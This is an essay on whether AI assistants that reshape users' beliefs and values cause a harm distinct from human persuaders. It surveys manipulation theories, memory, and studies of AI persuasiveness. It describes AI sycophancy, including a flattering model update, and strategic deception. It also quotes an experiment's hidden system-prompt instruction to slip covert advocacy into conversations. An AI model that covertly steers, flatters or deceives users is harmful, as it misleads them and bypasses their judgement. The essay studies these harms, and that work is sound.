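# Whether AI systems that shape their users' beliefs and values do a different harm from human persuaders

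## What counts as shaping a user's beliefs and values

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions, gives advice and carries out tasks through ordinary conversation. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are well-known examples. Each runs on a language model, which its developer first trains to predict the next word in a vast body of text and then trains further to give answers that people find useful. Hundreds of millions of people now come across AI-generated content every day, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted in the *International AI Safety Report*, and it can affect their opinions, purchases and actions. Much of this influence is welcome. For example, an assistant that explains how vaccines work can change a user's beliefs without wronging her.

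Many people consult the same AI assistant for months about their work, their health, their marriages and the news. Over that time, their opinions on disputed questions may change, and so may their sense of what is worth caring about. Friends, preachers, advertisers and political campaigns have always had such effects. The question is whether an AI system that changes a user's beliefs or values does a different harm from human persuaders, or the same harm by new means. If the harm is the same, the rules that societies already apply to human persuaders may be enough, perhaps with stricter enforcement. If it is different, legislators need a new rule and must be able to say what it forbids.

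The worry predates today's assistants. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes (2021) began by observing that persuasion mostly works badly. Political canvassing seemed to have small effects at best, and evolution should have made it hard for near-strangers to talk people into important changes. Friends and partners have much more time with a person than canvassers do, and Barnes guessed that their influence is much larger. An AI companion would have that time too. After some months it might sway a user about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner does, but whoever controlled the system would pick the opinions. Barnes gave a 30% chance that such a companion would become technically possible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, but admitted that the number was largely made up.

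Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, dropped intention from the definition of AI persuasion and counted any process by which an AI system alters its users' beliefs. One of their examples was Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who in 2022 examined the company's chatbot LaMDA for discriminatory language and became convinced that it was sentient, which Google had not intended.

### One year, three persuaders

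Suppose a woman uses the same AI assistant every day for a year, asking about emails to her boss, a sick parent, the news, and her savings. The assistant has a memory, so an answer in October can draw on what she typed in March. In January she opposes universal basic income (regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone) and puts her career ahead of nearly everything else. By December she supports the policy and thinks that free time and the people close to her matter more than promotion, but she cannot identify any conversation that changed her views.

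A friend could bring about the same two changes over the same year, mostly at dinner. So could a paid campaign canvasser who keeps coming back to her door. In each case she begins with the same beliefs and values and ends with the same new ones, so any difference in harm must come from how the change happened or what else came with it.

A user who changes her mind after talking to an AI may not have been harmed. Perhaps she thought hard and saw something she had missed. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) do not count a change in behaviour, or a habit of deferring to someone else's advice, as a harm in itself. They consider whether her picture of the world becomes less accurate and whether her judgements and actions no longer match her own values. They add that small distortions can compound. If she turns down a promotion in June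 because of a view she picked up in April, that view has already changed the life she describes to the AI in the autumn.

A year of daily use also changes how she hears the advice. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) suggests that people may give an assistant's words more weight once it is part of their personal and social lives, especially when they are unsure of themselves or going through a bad time. The same is true of friends, but much less so of the canvasser.

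### Beliefs, preferences and values

Her change of mind involves beliefs, preferences and values. A belief, such as that a basic income makes people work less, is about how things are and can be wrong. A preference is a liking that may apply only to the occasion, such as wanting short answers or a quiet restaurant. A value is a lasting principle by which a person judges what is good or right. Sharma and colleagues also distinguish values from shallow preferences that operate only in specific instances.

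They illustrate the difference with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead him to believe that the land is degraded scrub when it holds endangered species. It might leave his factual beliefs unchanged but push him, without his noticing, into the view that economic needs should override the environment. Or it might change neither his factual beliefs nor his values, but draft a public comment for him that doesn't express what he thinks.

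A good survey of the site can correct the mistake about the scrubland, but nothing comparable will settle whether a value judgement is the man's own. Sharma and colleagues ask whether the judgement is authentic to his values, which works well as long as those values don't change. In the year-long case, the woman's values were part of what changed, so her December outlook is a loss by her January priorities and a discovery by her new ones. This is a practical problem, since *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which chatbots changed participants' moral values.

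### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense, means changing what someone believes, values or does by communicating with them. Rational persuasion does this with honest reasons that the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or otherwise bypassing their judgement.

Suppose the assistant's answers push the woman towards supporting a basic income. If they do so by setting out what trials of the policy found, including the disappointing results and the cost, that is rational persuasion. Suppose instead that the assistant has a record of her fear of losing her job, and its answers mention that fear late at night whenever the conversation turns to politics. That looks like manipulation even if every sentence is true. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues (2023) treat deception as a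 special case of manipulation, which need not produce false beliefs. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) stresses that manipulators often hide their aims, or use emotional and cognitive weak points to avoid scrutiny. Persuasion is covert when its aim is hidden from the person, and accounts of manipulation differ on whether covert persuasion always qualifies.

Researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. Regulators cannot avoid the disagreement by banning all influence, because almost any AI system in contact with people will influence them, as Carroll and colleagues point out. Such a ban would prohibit AI chemistry tutors as well as AI propaganda.

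### How an assistant adapts to its user

Good persuaders adjust to the person they are talking to. An assistant can adapt in three ways, which differ in how long the adaptation lasts and how much of it the user can see.

The quickest form of adaptation happens within one conversation. The model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so if a user objects that a basic income costs too much, the next reply can address cost. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan, in *Can AI persuade us?*, contrast this with the static messages of older campaigns. A leaflet can't be changed to address a reader's objection. The adaptation is lost when the conversation ends, unless the system has stored something from it.

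Memory is one form of personalisation, which is adapting a system's answers to one user from a profile, past conversations or inference. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory developed. From April 2024, the assistant could save notes during a conversation, mostly when the user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that goes through past chats and extracts what seems useful without being asked. A 2026 version does this more thoroughly and keeps the results up to date, and users can read and correct a summary of what it has gathered. Memory saves users a good deal of repetition, but a persuader could also use it to work out which arguments will convince them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a system might go from fitting a user's preferences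 to shifting them in directions that someone finds profitable, while still appearing to serve her wishes.

Training on user feedback is the slowest route, and it changes the model itself. Developers have a model answer many prompts, score the answers, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Some of the scores come from users' approval, either directly or through a second model trained to predict what people will like. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the scoring, along with several other changes. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and fed their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it after three days. A model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy. User feedback is not its only source, and *Don't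 Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces it mainly to earlier stages of training.

The woman's thumbs-up is combined with many other people's ratings to shape a model that goes out to everyone, including users who never rated anything, so it does not tailor the model to her as memory does. She also has no summary page where she can inspect or correct the rating's effect.

### Instructed and unintended influence

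The company that offers an assistant to the public, called the operator, can give the model a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that applies to every conversation and that users normally do not see. Most of these instructions cover routine matters, such as what tone to take and which topics to avoid, but an operator can also instruct the model to promote a cause.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) gives an example of instructed influence, in which the operator or some other party tells the system to influence users. For a field experiment on basic income, the researchers added a passage headed "Private confidential goals" to the system prompt. The passage instructed the model to watch for moments when the conversation touched on jobs, taxes or poverty, mention basic income in passing, and add a sentence or two in its favour "as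 a natural continuation, not a lecture". For other participants, the researchers used the same passage but instructed the model to argue against basic income, so that it always opposed the view a participant already held. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which discusses its published rules for its models, OpenAI commits never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. This commitment does not bind other businesses that build on its models.

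Unintended influence arises from training or from the course of conversations. OpenAI's sycophantic update is one example. Another would be if the assistant's sympathy led the woman to complain more and more frankly about her job over a year. The system prompt can also help correct such influence. OpenAI hurriedly changed it to reduce the flattery while engineers restored the old model.

Some influence is hard to classify as intended or unintended. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which deals with robots, treats manipulation as intentional when designers build goals such as maximum engagement into a system. Nobody at a firm that does this chose what users should come to believe, so the change of belief is unintended. But the firm did choose a goal that a change of belief might serve, so it should not be surprised when one happens. In the year-long case, the user's assistant may or may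 not have had a hidden instruction about basic income, and the year could look the same to her either way.

### Reading the size of an effect

Researchers can't tell from one user alone how far an assistant changed her views, because other things also influence them, such as newspapers, conversations with colleagues or a parent's illness. Experimenters therefore compare groups. Suppose 1,000 people use an assistant with a persuasive instruction and 1,000 similar people use one with a neutral instruction, and afterwards all of them rate their agreement with basic income from 0 to 100. If the first group averages 54 and the second averages 50, the effect is 4 points.

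Other studies report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely opinions spread around their average. If the SD here is 25 points, the 4-point shift is 4 divided by 25, or 0.16 SD. If opinions follow a bell curve, the average user of the persuasive assistant is more favourable than about 56% of the comparison group, rather than the 50% expected with no effect. On a question where people differ less, with an SD of 10 points, the same 4-point shift is 0.4 SD.

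Researchers use percentage points to report both changes in average agreement and changes in the share of people who hold a view. A rise in support from 50% to 54% of participants differs from a 4-point rise in average agreement, which might not move anyone from opposing to supporting. Bengio and colleagues list experiments whose effects range from a 16.5-point drop in belief in conspiracy theories to a 40-point rise in an error rate, and these two effects should not be ranked by size. An average shift of 4 points could also mean either that everyone shifted by 4 or that one person in ten shifted by 40, and the difference matters when assessing harm.

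### Four senses of "distinct"

People who say that AI influence is a distinct harm may mean any of four things.

They may mean a wrong that humans cannot commit. One way to test this is to imagine that the canvasser has perfect recall, a free evening every day of the year and a record of what has pleased millions of other householders, and then ask whether the assistant could still do something to the woman that he could not. If the assistant could not, the wrong is not new in kind, however much easier machines have made it to commit.

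A more modest claim is that AI systems do the same wrong as human persuaders, but far more of it. A canvasser who lies can reach a few dozen households in an evening, while one paragraph in a system prompt can reach every user of a service, each in a private conversation fitted to that person. Hinds and colleagues say the main danger may lie in this scale, speed and coordination rather than in the power of any single message. On this view, a dishonest canvasser could have done the woman the same harm.

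Or the wrong may be a familiar one that the usual safeguards fail to prevent. Burtell and Woodside observe that people have had thousands of years to learn how to restrain one another through law, social norms and the market. A friend who misleads the woman risks the friendship, but an AI system has no reputation to lose in the way a person does. They also point out that the US Federal Trade Commission does not police "puffery", boasts such as "best product ever", presumably because customers discount them from an advertiser. Customers may not discount the same boast from an assistant they trust.

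Finally, the harm may be visible only across a whole population. A person's friends often disagree with one another, and canvassers have rivals on the other side, but a few widely used models could push millions of people the same way. Burtell and Woodside feared that human beliefs would come to follow those of AI systems, and so the views of the small group that runs them. Even a small push could change an election. If one voter in a hundred switches from the winning side to the losing side, a 50.5 to 49.5 result is reversed, though those voters may have heard only fair arguments.

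Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. If a hidden instruction makes an assistant lie to ten million shoppers about a rival's product, the wrong is an old one on an enormous scale, and deceptive advertising law may well cover it. An assistant that gives every user sound and honest reasons for a basic income wrongs none of them, but it could still narrow the range of opinion in a country. The claims also call for different remedies. A legislator who accepts only the claim about scale can keep the existing definition of the wrong and raise the penalties, while one who accepts only the claim about populations has to write a rule for cases where no individual user has a complaint.

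## How to tell wrongful influence from honest persuasion

All four claims assume that people can recognise wrongful influence. Philosophers still disagree about how to do so, and they designed most of their tests for people who manipulate other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a survey by Robert Noggle with a major revision in March 2026, sorts most of the proposals into three kinds, which define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery or as pressure. The year-long case is a good test of all three.

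### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

Influence bypasses reason when it changes what a person does without going through her deliberation. Subliminal adverts would be the clearest example if they worked as well as people imagine. On this literal reading, hardly anything in the year-long case bypasses reason, because the woman reads the assistant's answers, argues with her friend and interrupts the canvasser. A broader reading that covers every non-rational influence includes far too much. A smoker may learn nothing new from gruesome pictures of diseased lungs, yet few people think the pictures manipulate him. Few people think a friend is being manipulative when he says "imagine it was your own job", either.

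The philosopher Massimo Renzo has a more careful version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which manipulators exploit a person's ability to respond to reasons and interfere with it so that she responds badly. The assistant's late-night remark about the woman's fear of losing her job interferes with her reasoning if the fear makes her overestimate what a basic income would do for her, but it helps if her firm is about to close and she has been refusing to think about it. It is hard to say which reasons count, since her interests, her moral duties and the things she happens to care about can conflict.

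Trickery accounts extend the idea of deception. The trickster, like Iago in *Othello*, leads someone into a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the facts, or a fixation on something irrelevant. An assistant that reports only the successful trials of a basic income tricks the woman in this sense, and so does a canvasser who invents a figure. But many people would also call a friend manipulative for raising the subject at every dinner until she gives in, even though the friend has told her nothing false and she knows what the friend wants. Noggle replies that nagging also works through a mistake, because the person who gives in acts against her own better judgement. That is doubtful here, since conceding a point to save a friendship can be sensible.

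Defenders of trickery accounts also disagree about whether a belief or an emotion must be faulty by the persuader's own standards or only in fact. On the first view, a canvasser who sincerely repeats a wrong figure has not manipulated the listener. On the second, he has, and so has every teacher who passes on errors from an out-of-date textbook. Applying the first view to an AI assistant makes sense only if a language model has beliefs, which is disputed.

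Pressure accounts easily cover nagging. In one early example, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient, though unconvinced, takes it to keep on good terms with him. By this test, a sulking friend exerts the most pressure, the canvasser on the doorstep exerts a little, and the assistant exerts almost none unless its maker has built it to act hurt. However, a quiet lie puts no pressure on anyone, so most defenders say only that pressure is one way to manipulate. Some philosophers combine the accounts and define manipulation as trickery or pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this doesn't explain what the two have in common. That is less of a problem for legislators than for philosophers, since a statute can list the methods it forbids.

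Some influence may be unavoidable, but that doesn't make every kind acceptable. A developer might object that an assistant has to put its points in some order, and that any order will tilt the reader. Defenders of "nudges", which are small changes to how a choice is presented, say the same of doctors, who must mention either the 90% survival rate or the 10% death rate first. The encyclopedia compares this to a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into one another, but a man still isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

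### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly steers someone's decisions by exploiting her weaknesses as a decision-maker. Influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying. A canvasser with a badge and a clipboard hides very little, and the friend's opinions are no secret. An assistant with a confidential instruction to slip in a sentence for basic income, like the one in the eight-week experiment, is the clearest candidate for manipulation, because the woman can't easily read the instruction. But the definition also requires that the influence exploit a weakness, and an accurate sentence about a trial may not exploit any.

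Open guilt-tripping is a counterexample to the view that manipulation must be covert. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who do it are usually trying to hide their strategy and failing, and that once a person knows about an influence, she can take it into account like any other. Their reply is convincing for a seducer, but less so for a teenager who openly nags for a phone. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, also rejects covertness as a requirement, because advertisements and political messages can manipulate even people who recognize their purpose.

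Some experimental evidence suggests that concealment matters. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people asked for advice from a model that pursued a hidden, harmful objective. Some used an interface that pointed out the model's tactics and incentives during the conversation, and their beliefs moved 78% less towards the objective. But the interface also explained how the tactics could affect them and what harm might follow, so part of the drop may come from this warning rather than from revealing the tactics. About a fifth of the shift remained, which suggests that influence can work even when it is pointed out to people.

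It is also unclear what the woman would have to be unaware of. She may not know how the assistant arrives at its answers, how its developer trained it, or that a model wrote the article she is reading. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* leaves open which kinds of ignorance matter. If not understanding how an influence works were enough to make it covert, every assistant's influence would be covert, and so would every friend's. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires.

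Susser and colleagues think the deeper harm of hidden influence is to autonomy, a person's capacity to make her own decisions for reasons she recognises. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy needs to test that claim. If that is right, a hidden instruction might wrong the woman without reducing her autonomy.

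### Why intent is a weak test for software

Carroll and colleagues, in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, analyse manipulation in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to change its user if doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. Training on user feedback can create this incentive, since a user who has come to rely on her assistant may rate it more generously. The incentive doesn't prove manipulation, because training may never have led the system to act on it. Manipulation can also occur without the incentive, since a model can pick up manipulative phrasing from the novels in its training data. Carroll and colleagues still think incentives are worth tracking, because they expect many manipulative habits to come from incentives, which developers can change.

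Intent is harder to judge in an AI system than in a person. We know what a canvasser intends because somebody pays him to persuade us, and we can usually work out what a friend intends. With a language model, people disagree about whether it has intentions at all. Tarsney adds that even if they agreed that it does, they would struggle to say which ones, because thousands of years of experience with other people don't help us read machines. There may also be no human who intended to deceive. A political campaign could have a model write thousands of individual messages without anyone on the staff knowing that some are false. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) suggests that such unintended manipulation may be a much greater threat than people using AI to manipulate on purpose.

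Intent isn't a reliable test for people either. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty and could plausibly be called manipulative, although Joan doesn't consciously plan to do this. Marcia Baron, another philosopher, thinks it's enough for manipulation that a person wants her way and is reckless about how she gets it.

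But a definition of manipulation that ignores intent altogether would include accidents. During training, a system may try actions more or less at random to find which ones earn a reward, and occasionally one will happen to be covert and harmful. Calling that manipulation seems too broad to Carroll and colleagues. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* interprets intent as a systematic pattern of behaviour that serves some outcome, which excludes accidents without requiring the system to have a mind.

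A regulator could look at the operator's purpose rather than the machine's intentions. That works when a system prompt shows the purpose, as in the eight-week experiment, but not for OpenAI's sycophantic update, because nobody intended the sycophancy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a looser standard that would cover such cases, under which an algorithm is manipulative if its designer did not take enough care to prevent manipulation.

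Another substitute is what training rewarded. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) calls deception strategic when a system can produce true output but selectively misleads where an instruction or a reward favours it. Investigators could vary the reward and see whether the answers change. The paper cautions that it can be hard to tell from experiments whether a misleading answer was strategic or just wrong.

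The regulator could instead look only at the words and their effects. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, leaves out intent because a transcript doesn't reveal it. Auditors fix a set of facts and documents in advance and look for material misrepresentation, where the system commits itself to something that is unreliable by that standard. An assistant also fails if it gives way when a user insists on a falsehood. These failures are easy to check for, and the method catches the invented figure, but it would miss an accurate remark about job losses aimed at a frightened woman at one in the morning.

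Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, argues that definitions based on behaviour alone group dangerous systems with simple ones. He therefore brings beliefs and desires back into the definition, but counts any states that guide behaviour the way beliefs and desires do, so even a thermostat has them. A system then deceives strategically if it causes a person to hold a false belief, internally represents that belief as false, and causes it because it is steering towards the person believing it. This is a reasonable requirement for predicting danger, because a system that steers towards a false belief will probably find another way to produce it when one is blocked. But the woman is no better off if her assistant misled her without steering. Evidence about purpose or reward can show who should answer for the influence and whether it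 will recur, but she may have been wronged even without such evidence.

### Harm in the method and harm in the result

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, distinguish process harm, which comes from how a person was persuaded, from outcome harm, which comes from what the person then does. They define manipulative output as output likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. The definition doesn't mention intent. Manipulative output always does process harm, while rational persuasion does none but can still lead to outcome harm. For example, an AI system might give someone sound reasons to eat more healthily, and that person might then develop an eating disorder.

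Manipulation and outcome harm can also occur separately in the year-long case. Suppose the friend argues honestly for more free time, and the woman cuts her hours and can't pay the rent. She has suffered an outcome harm, but the friend hasn't manipulated her. If the canvasser uses a made-up statistic to frighten her into backing a policy, he has manipulated her even if the policy leaves her better off.

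It would be a mistake to judge influence only by its results. In his survey, Noggle imagines a woman who has left an abusive partner in her mind but is tempted to go back, and an acquaintance who manipulates her into staying away. Even people who approve may think it would have been better to help her honestly, which is hard to explain if harm to her were all that mattered. Results also depend on the comparison. People change anyway, so a user's earlier self is a poor baseline. It is better to compare her with the person she would have become without the assistant, but that baseline has problems too. She might have used a rival product or nothing at all, and she might have drifted towards more extreme views on her own, which would make it a questionable standard. Carroll and colleagues point out a similar problem with recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see online.

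Judging influence by its method rather than its outcome avoids much of this difficulty. El-Sayed and colleagues note that people widely agree manipulation is wrong, whereas advice to count calories can help one person and harm another who is already underweight. Real conversations can mix manipulation with honest persuasion, as in their example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames a client about his body. This mixing is a reason to judge the passages of a conversation separately, but it doesn't make the shaming acceptable.

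Measuring one kind of harm is also no substitute for measuring the other. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They counted manipulative cues in the model's messages and separately measured changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour. How often the model used these cues did not consistently predict how successfully it changed beliefs and behaviour. However, their measure of success also includes changes of mind caused by good arguments, so it is only a rough guide to harmful outcomes.

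### When the values themselves change

Changed values, unlike false beliefs, can't be checked against the facts. A woman persuaded to care more about her friends than about promotion will probably be glad of the change, but the same influence may have made her glad.

*choosing for changing selves i* explains the puzzle with two ordinary decisions. Whether to take an umbrella depends partly on how likely rain is and partly on how much a person minds getting wet. Whether to have a child also depends on what the person values, but having the child may change those values, so it is unclear whether she should go by the values she has now or the ones she will have later.

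Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagined a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will one day inherit large estates. He means to give the land to the peasants but suspects that his ideals will fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise not to, even if he begs her. In middle age he does beg her. She may feel that she owes loyalty to the young man and that her husband cannot release her from the promise. Parfit thought that memory, character and intention connect a person's earlier and later selves to varying degrees, and that when these connections are weak, the later self is in some ways like someone else.

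This suggests that an assistant could wrong the woman's January self even if her December self has no complaint. The claim is weak in her case, because a year usually leaves most of those ties in place, and she never asked anyone to hold her to her ambitions. If people always had to keep to their earlier values, they could never outgrow them.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is about preferences that adapt to what is available, like those of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster contrasted this with learning and with deliberately changing one's own desires. One sign of adaptation is that the old preference returns when the options do. Suppose the woman's firm passed her over for promotion in May, and the assistant spent the summer agreeing that titles don't matter. If she would eagerly accept a promotion in December, her new values look like consolation. But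 some people sensibly stop wanting what they cannot have, and a kind friend might have encouraged her in the same way.

L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that a person can't assess some experiences in advance, because she can't know what they will be like for her and they may change what she wants. Paul's examples include having a child and, as a hypothetical, becoming a vampire. She suggested that the real choice in such cases is whether to find out who one would become. Few people would call a year with a chatbot transformative in this sense, and in January the woman could imagine well enough what free evenings would be like. Still, prospective parents know that a large change may be coming, while nobody told the woman that asking for help with emails might lead to one.

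Nora Ammann, in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, focuses on how values change rather than on which values result. She compares two people who both come to love jazz, one of them by a process that most readers would find objectionable. Since the outcome is the same, the difference must lie in the process, and Ammann locates it in how far each person determined the change for herself. In the year-long case, the test is whether the woman could notice what was happening, hear other views and turn back. The friend's dinners probably meet this standard if she has other friends. A hidden instruction would make it much harder to meet. A drug for depression is an awkward case for the criterion because it may change what a patient cares about without any reasoning on her part. A defender can answer that the patient chose the treatment, though she may not have known what it would do to her.

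Ammann also warns against preventing legitimate changes in people's values. An assistant that remembers the woman's January ambitions and frames every answer around them might keep her working toward them long after she would otherwise have reconsidered.

Carroll and colleagues suggest a practical approach, which is to ask users in advance what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and to ask afterwards whether they approve of any change. If the woman says in January that she would like to worry less about work, and in December that she is glad she does, there is little to object to. If her answers conflict, they at least reveal a change that someone should explain. The company may be the wrong party to ask her, since it can profit from one answer.

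### Tarsney's test and the case for a stricter standard

Tarsney proposes judging a statement against what a person would believe and choose if she had been presented with all the publicly available information relevant to a question and had enough time to think about it. He calls these conditions semi-ideal because they don't assume that she reasons well or draws the right conclusions. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move her beliefs away from those she would endorse under those conditions. It is manipulative if it tends to move her towards a choice that she would, under those conditions, consider worse than the one she would otherwise have made. Applying the test doesn't require knowing a machine's intentions or having an official view of what is true.

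Suppose the woman thinks there is a 30% chance that a basic income would leave employment roughly unchanged, and that she would say 60% if she had full information. An answer that moves her to 50% passes, while one that moves her to 20% is deceptive. One that moves her to 95% is also deceptive, even though it pushes her in the right direction, because she ends up 35 points from her informed view instead of 30.

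Tarsney chose the user's own informed view as the standard to avoid paternalism. If the aim were only for people to believe what the evidence supports, a system could hide the side effects of vaccines to lead users to the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe, or exaggerate the short-term benefits of exercise to get them moving. Tarsney thinks developers should not have that power, since they would in effect be promoting their own beliefs and values.

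Under Tarsney's definition, an honest friend's true statement is deceptive if it moves the woman away from her informed view, as a description of one unusual trial might. That would be unfair as a judgment of the friend's character, but it describes a defect in a product quite well. A more serious problem is that information and time don't determine which values she reflects with. If the assistant has already changed her priorities, she may learn everything about work and family and still endorse the December choice. For changes of value, Tarsney's test should therefore be combined with a test of the process that produced them, such as Ammann's.

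Tarsney's case for holding AI to stricter standards than people starts from the mild deceptions we tolerate in one another. A lawyer says she is confident that the jury will find her client innocent, or a carmaker advertises its safety award without mentioning that a rival won one from a more credible organisation. We expect this and discount it, and because people are roughly equal in intelligence, nobody gains too much. AI systems may upset that balance by their scale alone, and they may learn to mislead people without saying anything that would get a human speaker into trouble. Users who trust them are also easy to steer. Tarsney admits that he follows his navigation app so blindly that it could easily route him past particular billboards. Competition may not restore the balance in time, since one party could win an election by getting a better system a few months before the other.

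Strict standards may also be easier to enforce on machines. Tarsney cites Evans and colleagues, who argued that AI systems could plausibly meet higher standards than people do, that a machine's freedom to lie deserves less protection, and that monitoring machines is cheaper. But strict standards would rule out some helpful statements. A teacher who tells a struggling student "I am confident that you can master this" may not believe it, and the student may be better off for hearing it. An assistant under Tarsney's standard would have to find something true to say. That seems a small loss for a product that millions of people consult.

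### A checklist, and where the tests disagree

Someone judging a particular case of influence can put these questions to it:

1. Did the persuader say anything false, or leave out something that the person would have wanted to know?
2. Did the influence work through a fear, a bias or a bad moment that had no bearing on the question?
3. Did disagreement cost her anything, such as a friendship or another hour of nagging?
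4. Was there an aim or a sponsor that she didn't know about and couldn't easily have discovered?
5. Who wanted the change? If nobody did, did training reward it, and did the developer take care to prevent it?
6. With the available information and enough time, would she endorse the belief or the choice?
7. If her values changed, could she have noticed and turned back, and what does she say about it by her old values as well as her new ones?

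The tests agree about a canvasser who lies and a friend who argues honestly, but they come apart in cases like these:

| Case | Trickery or pressure? | Hidden influence, as Susser and colleagues define it? | Intent to mislead? | Tarsney's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend openly nags her into agreeing | Pressure | No | No | Fails only if she would reject the view on informed reflection |
| A canvasser sincerely repeats a wrong figure | Disputed | No | No | Deceptive if it moves her away from her informed view |
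| An assistant follows a secret instruction but makes only fair and accurate points | Neither, unless hiding the aim is itself a trick | The aim is hidden, but there may be no weakness to exploit | No | Passes if she ends up nearer her informed view |
| After user feedback training, an assistant praises her weak arguments | Trickery, if intent isn't required | No, because nobody intended it | No | Deceptive if she grows surer of a view she would drop |
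| An assistant exaggerates the benefits of exercise, and she is glad she took it up | Trickery | Yes, if it exploits a weakness | Yes, if the operator asked for it | Deceptive about the benefits, but not manipulative about the choice |

A test based on intent misses the flattering assistant, which is a serious flaw because real products have behaved that way. Judging only by results excuses the exaggeration about exercise. A rule for assistants should therefore start with the method, meaning misrepresentation, irrelevant pressure and the exploitation of weaknesses, whether or not anyone planned it. Tarsney's test can then show whether a disputed method misleads people. The secret instruction remains a hard case, because an honest friend might have said every sentence the woman reads. She doesn't know that somebody arranged for her to read them, and telling her would fix that without suppressing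 any argument.

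## How AI compares with human persuaders in one conversation

A method of persuasion that wrongs people does more damage if it usually works, so judging the harm involves both how fairly an assistant persuades and how well. Researchers can compare how well AI systems and people persuade by giving them the same task, although many early comparisons favoured one side.

### What a fair comparison needs

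Researchers have to randomly assign people to talk to an AI or a person, since people who choose to consult a chatbot may be easier for it to persuade. A control group should talk about something unrelated, because people who answer the same question twice often give slightly different answers. The AI and the human persuaders should argue for the same positions in the same medium, and the humans need skill and motivation. If an AI beats an online worker who earns a flat fee for defending a policy he doesn't care about, we learn little about how it would do against a professional canvasser.

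Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) designed the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* to meet these conditions. The team, which included researchers from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in four experiments. In the first three, each participant rated one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a partner for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. Software randomly assigned each participant a human or an AI partner, and nobody told participants which they had. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic. The researchers instructed the AI persuaders, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in Hackenburg's earlier experiments.

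### Debaters and canvassers against AI

The weakest human opponents were 132 ordinary people recruited online. To find stronger ones, the team ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited back the most persuasive tenth, of whom 87 took part. It also hired 56 elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the ten policies themselves. The team also brought in 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each. The top persuaders in every group except the ordinary recruits could win up to £1,000.

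| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | About 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | About 8 paid hours of research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

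Every human group changed some minds, but the AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points on average and had a larger effect than the humans on all ten policies. Of the participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. Even the most persuasive human, a debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, which is below the AI average.

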